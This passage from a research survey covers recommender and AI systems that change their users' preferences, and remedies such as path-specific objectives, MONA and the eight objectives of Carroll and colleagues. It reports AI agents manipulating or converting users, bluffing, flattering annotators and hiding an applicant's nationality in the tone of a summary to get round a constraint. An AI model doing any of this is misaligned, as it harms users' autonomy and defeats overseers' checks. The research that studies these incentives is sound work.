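Records can also mislead more subtly, because the recommender is learning too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed people more of one category of video. The effect outlasted the boost because the recommender had learned from people's responses and kept showing them a different feed. In the logs, this would look just like a lasting change of taste. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, argue that ordinary engineering practices cause similar problems, for example when one part of a system chooses items using information that another part ignores.

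Better records would make preference shifts easier to estimate. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that platforms log, with each item a user saw, another item the algorithm might have shown instead, and the relative probabilities of the two. Because the choice between them was random, a comparison can show the item's effect even if hidden factors influence both the user's tastes and the choice of the pair. The estimate applies to content as the current algorithm selects it, so it may not hold for a recommender that selects differently.

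Evidence is especially lacking over long horizons. In one live test of a reinforcement-learning video recommender, a change to the method raised watch time by 0.85%. Such systems are built on the premise that today's recommendation affects the user tomorrow, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the test did not establish that the gain came from this effect. It is therefore not known whether the recommender raised watch time by changing its users, even though it was deployed and designed to plan ahead.

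Several groups have compared simulated users with real ones on simpler questions. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) trained a simulator on real logs to test new ways of asking music listeners which artists they like, then checked it against records from 500,000 users after launch. The simulator performed strongly. The researchers attributed this to varied training data and to a new policy that was not radically different from the old ones. A recommender that has learned to change its users' preferences would not meet the second condition.

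In a harder comparison, *UserArena* (2026) had eight simulators predict the difference in click rates between two ways of ranking products that a shopping platform had already tested on real customers. The best predicted 71% of the real difference. Five predicted less than a third of it, one of them almost none, and two based on versions of GPT-6 overestimated it, one by a factor of more than two. All eight correctly predicted which ranking would get more clicks. These predictions were about immediate clicks, which can be checked against real data. A forecast of preferences feeds each simulated click back into the next prediction, and *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that small errors about how users respond can then build up into false conclusions about their long-term welfare.

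## Can the incentive to shift preferences be removed instead?

A penalty on preference shifts requires designers to say which shifts they trust, and gives the system an incentive to steer people towards those shifts. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives are meant to leave the system with nothing to gain from any change in people's preferences, so designers would not have to specify which preferences are good.

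### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. State is delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). People's preferences are a typical case. It may be wrong for a company to rank its users' possible political views, and even where a sensible ranking exists, the designers may not be able to describe it. Other kinds of state are subtle for different reasons. For example, the law may forbid rewarding a trading system for moving a market price, or an agent may be able to alter the mechanism that delivers its reward.

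Leaving delicate state out of the reward function does not protect it, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still gain by changing users' preferences. Removing that incentive makes people safe only if their preferences are also stable, meaning unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at them. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Requiring people to type out a command in full before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit state that, like those files, is easy to harm on purpose but hard to harm by accident.

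### Crediting only some effects

A path-specific objective credits the agent only with effects that travel along chosen causal paths, which in this case are the ones that do not pass through preferences. A click that a recommendation earns by suiting the user's present tastes counts, but later clicks that it earns by changing those tastes do not. To score a possible action a, the designer proceeds as follows:

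1. Choose a default action, ā, and work out how the person's preferences would develop after it. Call this course of preferences $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$.
2. Simulate the agent taking a instead, and then following the policy π that it expects to follow later.
3. At each later step of the simulation, replace the person's preferences with the ones from $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. This is called imputing them.
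4. Add up the reward.

With $\mathcal{U}$ for total reward, an ordinary agent and a path-specific agent choose their actions by

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a}\,\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

The imputed preferences are the same whichever action the agent is considering, so it has no control incentive over them.

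Suppose Bob's AI has this objective, with doing nothing as the default. An ordinary agent accepts the initial −100 from natural Bob to get the gains that follow his conversion. In the path-specific simulation, Bob stays natural after the showing, so those gains never appear and the AI leaves him alone, however long its horizon.

### The person on the path

In Farquhar and colleagues' own example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns a reward of only 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

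| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. In the path-specific agent's simulation, the person stays on the path even when pushed, so pushing them and then taking the short path earns nothing. The path-specific agent therefore takes the long path, for a reward of 1.

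In a case this simple, a designer could just penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's plan would be worth −1, so the long path would be better. The path-specific agent takes the long path without a penalty, though someone still has to decide that the person's position is delicate.

The agent can also respond to changes it did not aim to cause. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version that takes a random action one time in ten, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short path, because its next calculation starts from where the person now is. This raises its average reward to 1.43, or 0.9 after deducting the penalty for the accidents. The researchers think designers often want this flexibility. It could be less welcome in a recommender, since a system that accidentally radicalised a user would then serve them radical content.

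### Choosing the preferences to impute

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of choosing the imputed preferences:

| Method | Imputed preferences | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Those the person would have if a trusted policy were in charge | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| Baseline rule | Those given by a rule for how preferences usually develop | The designer knows how preferences tend to change |
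| Frozen state | Those the person has now, or had at the start | The designer can record them and expects little change |

They consider the baseline policy the most principled option and treat the other two as heuristics for when it is impractical. With any of these methods, the imputed values must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the control incentive returns. In the extreme case, imputing the preferences that the agent's actions would actually produce restores the ordinary objective.

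A frozen state corresponds to initial preferences and a random baseline policy to natural preferences, the two safe shifts in the previous section. Each has the same weaknesses as its counterpart.

### Krueger's recommender again

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues used the simulated news recommender in which Krueger and colleagues had found that population-based training increased preference shifts. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a recommender may build loyalty by giving good service. They then used imputed interests instead of real ones to calculate the score by which training selects the best recommenders.

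They tried all three kinds of imputation. The baseline policy was a random feed, the baseline rule made each user's favourite topic slightly more appealing at every step, and the frozen state kept interests as they were at the start. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in users' interests by a similar amount, with the baseline policy marginally ahead. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, users' loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

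Users' interests still drifted. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because people in this simulation always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already prefer. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, rotating recommenders among copies of the environment, initially reduced drift by slowing learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

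### Why the shift has no upper limit

Some of the drift in the simulation came from selecting recommenders that benefited from it, and some was a side effect of recommending anything at all. A path-specific objective removes the incentive for the first kind of drift but doesn't prevent the second, because an agent that is indifferent to people's preferences will still change them as much as its other aims require.

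Such side effects can be large and systematic. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also the content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise this user would still do so by choosing the most interesting item each day. They call this an incentivised side effect and leave the problem to future work.

The two examples from earlier sections show how this can happen. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he joins, the path-specific agent ignores its effect on his later preferences and shows him the content he now likes at every step, so he never recovers. In the clickbait example, the agent ignores the user's later disillusionment and shows the clickbait, just as the short-sighted system did. An ordinary agent with a longer horizon would have protected the user's trust.

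The designer could avoid the clickbait problem by treating trust as robust state, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. The agent would then keep its incentive to preserve trust and lose only its incentive to influence tastes. But the designer would have to clearly separate trust from tastes, and an agent with an incentive to build trust might do so manipulatively. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which parts of the state are delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

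A penalty on the shift itself also discourages side effects, because it lowers the system's score whether or not the system gained from the change. But the penalty gives the system a control incentive over preferences. If a user starts to change for reasons of their own, a system penalised for departures from their initial preferences may gain by preventing the change. A path-specific agent that updates its model of the user would follow the change. Krueger and colleagues say that having no incentive to change people's preferences is often better than having one to preserve them, since nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

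In practice the two methods are more similar than this suggests. The penalty in the previous section amounts to a weighted sum of three scores, based on users' present, initial and natural preferences. If its two multiples add up to one, the score from present preferences drops out, and the system is scored only by preferences it cannot change, much as under a path-specific objective. One causal path remains, because what users click on still depends on the preferences they have actually acquired. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* accordingly puts both methods in one category. It also considers a strict constraint, under which preferences must develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This limits the shift, but in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy left is to do nothing.

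### What experiments cannot measure

A path-specific objective needs an estimate of how much reward an action would bring if preferences did not respond to it. Experiments cannot in general provide this estimate, however much data they collect, except for effects that take a single step. Suppose a recommendation leads someone to follow a new account. The account gives them more to click on, which should count towards the agent's reward, but it may also change their tastes, which should not count. To measure the first effect alone, an experimenter would need someone whose feed includes the account but whose tastes develop as if they had never followed it.

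A simulation can include such a person, because the programmer can overwrite one variable without changing the others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose computing the objective in simulation, and note that weaker assumptions may sometimes be enough to bound it. But the method then depends on a model of how real people's preferences change, and the penalty has the same weakness. Designers must also be able to observe preferences at least partly and draw the correct causal diagram.

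Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, show how a learned model can leave the incentive in place. In their example, a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons can match a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace, so that the player loses, decides the mace is the key to winning, and buys one. To remove the incentive, a designer has the AI predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But a player who loses to a mace also learns something about how to fight with one. In the data, players who have seen the mace in use both overrate it and know how to handle it, and other players do neither. A model that attributes the purchases to opinion and a model that attributes them to skill therefore both fit the data perfectly. If the AI learns the second model, resetting the player's opinion doesn't change its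 predictions, and it keeps matching new players with opponents who carry the mace.

This problem becomes more serious the more closely preferences are tied to other things the system tracks. In a recommender, they are tied to viewing history, followed accounts and knowledge of the subject. Armstrong and Gorman add that an AI with a lot of data may find a few people for whom the usual link between preferences and other traits does not hold, such as an artist who buys the mace for its looks, and then treat everyone as if they were like that artist.

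### Frozen preference models

One way to use a frozen state in a recommender is to model a user's original opinions and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts, rather than the user's actual clicks. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed a design of this kind, which Armstrong and Gorman criticised.

A commenter on their essay describes a case where freezing the model works. A system lines up five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click on. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five cat posts earn just under one click on average, while five panda posts earn two, so an ordinary system shows pandas. A system with a frozen model assumes a 0.4 chance for every panda post,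 which gives about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats. The commenter also points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whichever it picks.

The model is also hard to build. Carey and colleagues suggested learning it from data in which each user sees only one post, so that no earlier post could have influenced them. This would throw away most of the data a platform has about its users.

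A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a user who becomes interested in politics of their own accord and starts clicking on occasional political articles. A system that relies on the old model would keep showing them very little politics. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but those clicks also reflect the system's influence on the user. A designer would need to tell natural changes from induced ones, and Kasirzadeh and Evans regard that as an unsolved problem.

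### Borrowing from work on reward tampering

The frozen model is one of a set of proposals for preventing reward tampering, which is when an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. Farquhar and colleagues present several of these proposals as special cases of their framework, where the reward process is the delicate state. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of them do not work for recommenders.

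In the tampering problem they have in mind, the reward function has hidden parameters with a correct value, such as what the agent's owner really wants. The agent's actions do not affect this value, but they can affect the agent's estimate of it. Because the agent earns reward according to the estimate, it can gain by corrupting it. In a recommender, the reward function is fixed and known, at one point per click, so there is nothing in it to corrupt. The hidden quantity is the user's interests, which determine what happens next and which the agent's actions do affect. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore class user tampering as "transition tampering".

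Three of the main fixes assume that the hidden parameters, here the user's interests, have no direct effect on the next state. This assumption fails for a recommender, because its state is a record of clicks and interests affect clicks. A designer could satisfy the assumption only by deleting that record, but then the system could not learn what users like. Of the proposals that Kasirzadeh and Evans examine, only the frozen model does not need the assumption.

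This argument counts against those earlier fixes more than against path-specific objectives in general. Farquhar and colleagues' model allows delicate state to affect the rest of the world, and they point out that work on reward tampering often rules this out. Their method still needs a good forecast of people's preferences, so the two papers largely agree on the practical difficulty.

### Later tests of related ideas

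In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one, an agent that may be weak or strong chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent learned to bluff by defending even when weak. When the researchers removed the effect of the agent's choice on the opponent during training, the agent learned to retreat when weak. In the other game, the agent sees a number and sends a report to a partner, who has to guess the number. The agent can score only by influencing the partner, so it learned nothing with a path-specific objective. An agent trained with a different method, which checks each new policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones, learned to report honestly.

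The second game shows a risk for systems meant to change people. If a language tutor's reward depended entirely on what its pupil came to understand and enjoy, and the designer treated all of that as delicate, the tutor would have no incentive to teach.

The more recent *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which replaces the agent's optimisation of future rewards with human foresight. The agent maximises only $r^I + r^A$, its immediate reward plus an overseer's rating of how useful the action looks for the future. The paper proves that such an agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards. The overseer has to judge the plan in advance, because rewarding results would restore that incentive.

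The researchers tested this with loan applications. A language model had to summarize each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone, in a dataset where nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, but with MONA it did not. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model signaled nationality again.

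The other two tests involved writing code and pushing blocks around a grid. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the grid again to test several forms of approval, including learned ones. In short pilot runs, agents with learned approval never cheated but became much less capable. None of these experiments includes a person whose preferences can change, so they do not show whether MONA would reduce influence on users.

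MONA will probably help only to a limited extent. It targets plans that need several steps, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that it cannot stop a chatbot from choosing a single flattering reply. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, notes that the usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of individual replies, is already much like MONA. Most of the pandering that Williams and colleagues found took only a turn or two. The agent also keeps an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. That risk may be manageable with an independent overseer, but if the user gives the approval, the agent has an incentive to influence the person whose preferences the designer hoped to protect.

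## Which of a person's changing preferences should count?

The remedies considered so far all rely on an evaluation by the user as they were at the start, the user as they would have become under a random feed, or an overseer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* examines whose evaluation an AI should maximise. It compares eight objectives and gives an example that counts against each. Some reward the AI for influence that the person has good reason to resent, and others rule out almost every action.

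### Eight objectives

In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and the sums run over all H steps. Natural Bob scores conspiracy content at −100 and being left alone at +10, while influenced Bob scores conspiracy content at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob starts in his natural state unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | What the AI maximises, in expectation | Best policy for Bob |
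|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Always show the content (over three or more steps) |
| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Always show it |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | Never show it if he starts natural, always if he starts influenced |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta \mathbb{P}(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | Never show it |
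| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies with $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Never show it |
| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | Never show it while he is natural, always while he is influenced |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ for one chosen θ* | Never show it if θ* is natural Bob, always if θ* is influenced Bob |
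| ParetoUD | No sum: every self must accept the policy (defined below) | Never show it |

Real-time reward scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, and Bob's conversion is an example of how this can go wrong. Final reward scores every moment by the preferences the person ends up with. People often understand an experience better once it is over, and a patient may be glad of a treatment they hated at the time. But the AI can influence those final preferences. Even with a horizon of one, it does best to convert Bob, because converted Bob scores the step at +100, whereas natural Bob would have scored being left alone at +10. Final reward ignores natural Bob's objection to the first showing. Real-time reward counts it, which is why conversion takes three steps to become the better choice under that objective.

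A system that maximises myopic reward gains nothing from making later rewards easier to earn, but it still favours clickbait and keeps showing conspiracy content to Bob if he already likes it.

Privileged reward suits a designer who is convinced that one of the person's possible selves is right. Some philosophers would choose an ideal observer, who is calm, impartial and fully informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is a similar idea, which uses what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Designers have no access to either of these idealized selves, and a designer who chooses an ordinary self has to defend the choice. If the designer chooses influenced Bob, the AI changes Bob into that self.

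### Reward lock-in

Initial reward does not always remove the problem, even though the person's later preferences never enter the score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he likes, his initial preferences favour conspiracy content at every step, so the AI keeps showing it and prevents the recovery that would happen if it did nothing. If he recovered by chance anyway, the AI would convert him again over his objections.

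Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", meaning that an AI holds a person to the preferences they had at one time, even if they later change their mind. They adapt the term from "value lock-in", the fear that advanced AI could keep a whole society's values from changing. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because the AI's actions keep him in the state where he asks for more.

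The cooking game from earlier is a less sinister example. A player who cares only about delivering plates wanders over to the onions and could drop one in a pot on the way back with almost no extra effort. This would raise the team's score, but it would also make the player like both jobs equally. A robot that serves the player's original preferences therefore has a reason to stop the player from adding the onion.

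Natural shifts reward avoids some of this by scoring each step with the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would naturally recover by the second step. If the AI works out this natural course only once, at the beginning, it shows him conspiracy content once and then stops. If it replans at every step, it treats each step as the first, with Bob still a conspiracy theorist, so it keeps showing him the content and he never recovers.

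Constrained real-time reward prevents both conversion and lock-in, but it also rules out any change a tutor or therapist might bring about, even one the person would have been grateful for.

### Derek the poet

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man they call Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He has done nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

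Suppose the ambitious Derek scores each year as a poet at +10, the unhappy poet he becomes scores it at −10, and both score a year without poetry at 0. If the AI starts encouraging him in the first of ten years, he spends the other nine as a poet. By his initial preferences, this is worth 90, compared with 0 for being left alone, so an AI with the initial reward objective pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it. By the preferences he has during those nine years, they are worth −90. The AI would do the same if the unhappy poet scored each year at −1,000, so there is no limit to how badly off it could leave him by his later preferences.

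Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI Derek would stay ambitious. So does privileged reward if the designer privileges the ambitious Derek. Under final reward, the AI keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He gives up poetry, his ambition returns, and he now thinks the nine years he hated at the time were exactly what he wanted. Under real-time reward, which had a bad result for Bob, the AI leaves Derek alone.

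Carroll and colleagues class pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable, but add that readers may disagree. Derek's ambition allowed for unhappiness from the beginning, and some people do enter monasteries accepting that they may be unhappy there. The AI's influence is harder to defend in another of their examples. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By Charlie's original preferences, this is a complete success that raises his score from −1 to 0. By the preferences of the anxious Charlie, who now wants three, the same two units score −5.

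### What current training methods resemble

Carroll and colleagues match most of these objectives to existing or plausible ways of training AI, mainly according to when people give feedback. Training a chatbot on the sum of users' ratings of each reply comes close to real-time reward, as with clicks. If users instead rate the whole conversation once, when it ends, the objective is close to final reward. If developers learn a user's preferences first and then train the chatbot on long simulated conversations, it is close to initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way on the preferences of someone who endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought could keep encouraging those patterns after the person would otherwise have begun to question them.

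Ordinary RLHF fits two of the objectives, depending on what the researcher counts as a step. Annotators read complete responses and choose between them. If each word or word fragment is a step, the annotator judges every step in the state of mind the full response left them in, which resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may explain why such training can teach models to flatter, sound authoritative or hide information. If each response is a step, training covers only one step, which resembles myopic reward.

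A bigger difference between RLHF and Bob's situation is that the annotators are usually not the people who will use the chatbot, so the training gives it an incentive to influence the annotators. To call this final reward, one has to assume that each annotator begins every comparison in the same state of mind, and that coming to favour a response while reading it counts as a change of preference. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea. Whether the chatbot's learned habits then change users' preferences is a separate question that needs evidence from users.

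The matches also depend on the earlier assumptions linking clicks to real-time reward. Where those assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues treat the resulting mixture of judgements as a privileged reward, which may not belong to any state a real person could be in. They offer the comparison as an informal starting point. It seems most reliable for recommenders, where the person who clicks is also the person whose preferences may change.

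### Changes that every self accepts

ParetoUD, the last of the eight objectives, permits influence but requires every one of the person's possible selves to accept it. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total of $R_\theta$ under policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if no reachable self would have preferred inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

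ParetoUD requires a policy that is both UD and Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy is at least as good for every self and strictly better for at least one. Each self compares policies only on its own scale, so nobody has to decide how many of natural Bob's points equal one of influenced Bob's. Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a deal is "individually rational" if no party would do better by staying out of it.

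ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI can talk Taylor into either career, and Taylor would then prefer the one they entered. But every version of Taylor, including the undecided one, agrees that staying undecided is worst, so encouraging either career is unambiguously desirable and Pareto efficient. ParetoUD does not determine which career to encourage, so the AI may choose Taylor's career arbitrarily.

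Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because every self judges policies against inaction, and inaction ties with itself. Often no other policy qualifies. Natural Bob loses 110 points, compared with being left alone, each time he is shown conspiracy content, so he rejects every policy that includes it. The unhappy Derek loses 10 points for any year as a poet, so he rejects poetry. More generally, if inaction is the single best policy for at least one reachable self, no other policy qualifies.

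Even selves the AI would never bring about have that veto. Suppose Bob's AI could also show him gardening videos, which natural Bob would love and influenced Bob would detest. Influenced Bob is reachable, because some policy would produce him, so his objection rules out the gardening videos even if the AI never shows any conspiracy content. ParetoUD may therefore let an AI do less for someone when the AI has more ways of damaging them.

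In other cases ParetoUD is too permissive. It approves of making Charlie anxious, because every Charlie, whatever his target, would rather drink two units than one. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives a human example with the same structure, about someone deciding whether to adopt a child:

| | Value of staying child-free | Value of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
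| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

A nudge towards adoption would be unambiguously desirable, because the person prefers parenthood both before and after adopting. Yet it would replace a life they value at 120 while living it with one they value at 12 while living it. Pettigrew concludes that approval before and after is not enough if each self judges by its own current values. ParetoUD misses the fall from 120 to 12 because it never compares one self's scores with another's. Making that comparison would require a common scale, which ParetoUD was designed to do without.

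### Four philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers have mostly discussed these questions as problems for a person making their own decisions. In Parfit's original example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man wanted for years to be a poet and then lost the desire. Few people think his old ambition gives him any reason to write poems now. Parfit used such cases to argue against the view that a rational person should give equal weight to every part of their life, since that view implies the lost ambition should still count. He preferred the present-aim theory, on which what someone has most reason to do depends on their present aims, with no special weight for future ones.

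Carroll and colleagues consider this theory roughly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps with the AI consulting the person's current preferences each time it plans. Such an AI would leave natural Bob alone but keep influenced Bob as he is. It would encourage Derek while he was ambitious and stop once he hated poetry. His ambition would then return, and the cycle would repeat. An obvious objection is that the theory gives Derek no reason to avoid misery he can foresee unless he already cares about it.

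Parfit also describes a case in which someone else has to choose between a person's selves. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her. When he does ask, Parfit suggests, she may feel that she has obligations to two different people. An AI would be in her position if natural Bob told it never to show him conspiracy content, whatever he said later. Following that instruction would protect Bob from his converted self, but the same rule would let a converted Bob forbid the AI from helping him recover.

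In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who knows they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. He argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it while you are leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. This favours leaving Derek alone, because he would dislike his life as a poet while living it, whereas if he never writes, he has only an unfulfilled ambition. For Bob, though, it favours conversion, because he is delighted with his life once influenced. Carroll and colleagues object that this approach relies on the judgement of future selves, which is questionable when an AI may have shaped it.

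The approach also needs a standard for comparing the two lives. The person's preferences are supposed to supply it, but the choice between the lives changes those preferences. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the problem is deeper, because anyone who holds both that preferences determine what is better for a person and that desires determine what is good for them risks incoherence.

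Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a company whose members are their past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions, but on behalf of them all. To value a possible life, it takes a weighted average of the values that the selves in that life give to it:

$$U_{\text{global}}(\text{life}) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(\text{life}), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

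On Pettigrew's view, a person's present self decides how much weight to give the preferences of each of their selves. It generally owes every self some weight, but it may give more to selves it identifies with and none to selves whose values it finds morally abhorrent. Past selves can count too, contrary to the usual view that a lost ambition doesn't. Pettigrew imagines a woman who spent years preparing to be a musician, gave up time with her friends to practise, and now wants only to study physics. He argues that she may owe some weight to the earlier selves whose sacrifices she has benefited from.

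With the illustrative scores above, Pettigrew's average is higher for poetry if Derek gives his ambitious self more than half the weight. Over ten steps, converting Bob is worth −1,000 to natural Bob and +1,000 to influenced Bob, while leaving him alone is worth 100 to the natural Bob who lives that life. The average is therefore higher for conversion if natural Bob's weight is below 45%. If every step's self had equal weight, the nine later selves would outweigh the first in both cases. This would keep Derek out of poetry but turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, as real-time reward does.

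For nudges, Pettigrew requires the weighted average to favour the change both before and after it happens. This requirement blocks the adoption in the table above. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. The requirement would also protect natural Bob if he gave himself at least 45% of the weight.

The test protects people less when a later self has very strong preferences. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values staying child-free at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once they had a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38, so the government may nudge this person into adopting a child they do not now want. The nudge would be allowed even if the future parent got only one-twentieth of the weight. An AI that could make people enthusiastic enough about their new lives could pass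 the test in the same way, unless those people gave almost no weight to the selves it created.

Pettigrew acknowledges that an outsider may struggle to discover someone's weights, and that many people have never set any. Carroll and colleagues object that people who reset their weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. They also find it unclear how to separate weights from values, since natural Bob's −100 may already reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

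L. A. Paul doubts that people can make these comparisons at all. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses choices that change what a person cares about and whose results they cannot imagine beforehand, such as having a first child. On this view, Derek cannot work out whether becoming a poet would be worth it, because he does not know what it would be like for him. Paul suggests that he could still choose it to discover what that life is like and who he would become. One reply is that Derek can ask other poets and treat his own future feelings as one more uncertainty. Paul answers that a choice based on other people's reports, against his own sense of what matters, would not be authentically his.

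A DR-MDP avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI knows every self's reward function. An AI that had observed thousands of poets might predict Derek's feelings better than he could. But relying on a person's later approval raises another problem. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged judge themselves better off as a result. As Pettigrew recounts, Paul and Sunstein pointed out that this test often goes wrong when the nudge changes people's values, because their new values then lead them to approve of it. Bob's conversion would easily pass the test, but Paul's own suggestion would not justify it, since Bob never chose to find out what being a conspiracy theorist was like.

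## Can a formal model tell acceptable influence from manipulation?

Diana is tired. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she applies these scores even to times when she is tired and would not want a nudge.

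These numbers are the same as Bob's. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues use the two stories to show that the same DR-MDP can describe both an influence that most people would object to and one that many would welcome.

Suppose the AI should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The two stories have the same numbers, so any rule U for scoring trajectories gives corresponding trajectories the same score, and the same policies are optimal in both. An AI that maximises real-time reward over three or more steps will nudge Diana but also convert Bob. One that maximises initial reward will leave both alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even where exactly one behaviour is right, the mathematical structure of a DR-MDP may not be enough to identify it. The argument needs only one pair of stories with the same numbers and opposite right answers.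 It doesn't have to be this pair, which some readers will reject because they think tired Diana is entitled to her rest and nudging her is paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues accept in principle the objection that the model is incomplete and should include anything relevant to the choice in its states or rewards, but they doubt that anyone could do this in practice. A designer who knows which story applies can choose a suitable objective by hand. But a social media recommender influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and nobody can write a separate objective for each. The scores in two such stories also don't have to match exactly, since a range of scores leads to the same optimal policy.

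The definition of a DR-MDP shows some of what is missing. The transition function records that an action moves a person from one cognitive state to another, but not whether it does so by deceiving them or by getting them off the couch. The reward function $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ does not take the person's next cognitive state as an input, so a wish to become a different sort of person can enter only as an opinion about the AI's actions. Only the AI chooses actions, and anything Bob or Diana might do to resist is hidden in the transition probabilities. To tell acceptable influence from manipulation, a model would need to represent how the AI changes people, what they think of the change, and whether they can stop it.

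### Preferences about preferences

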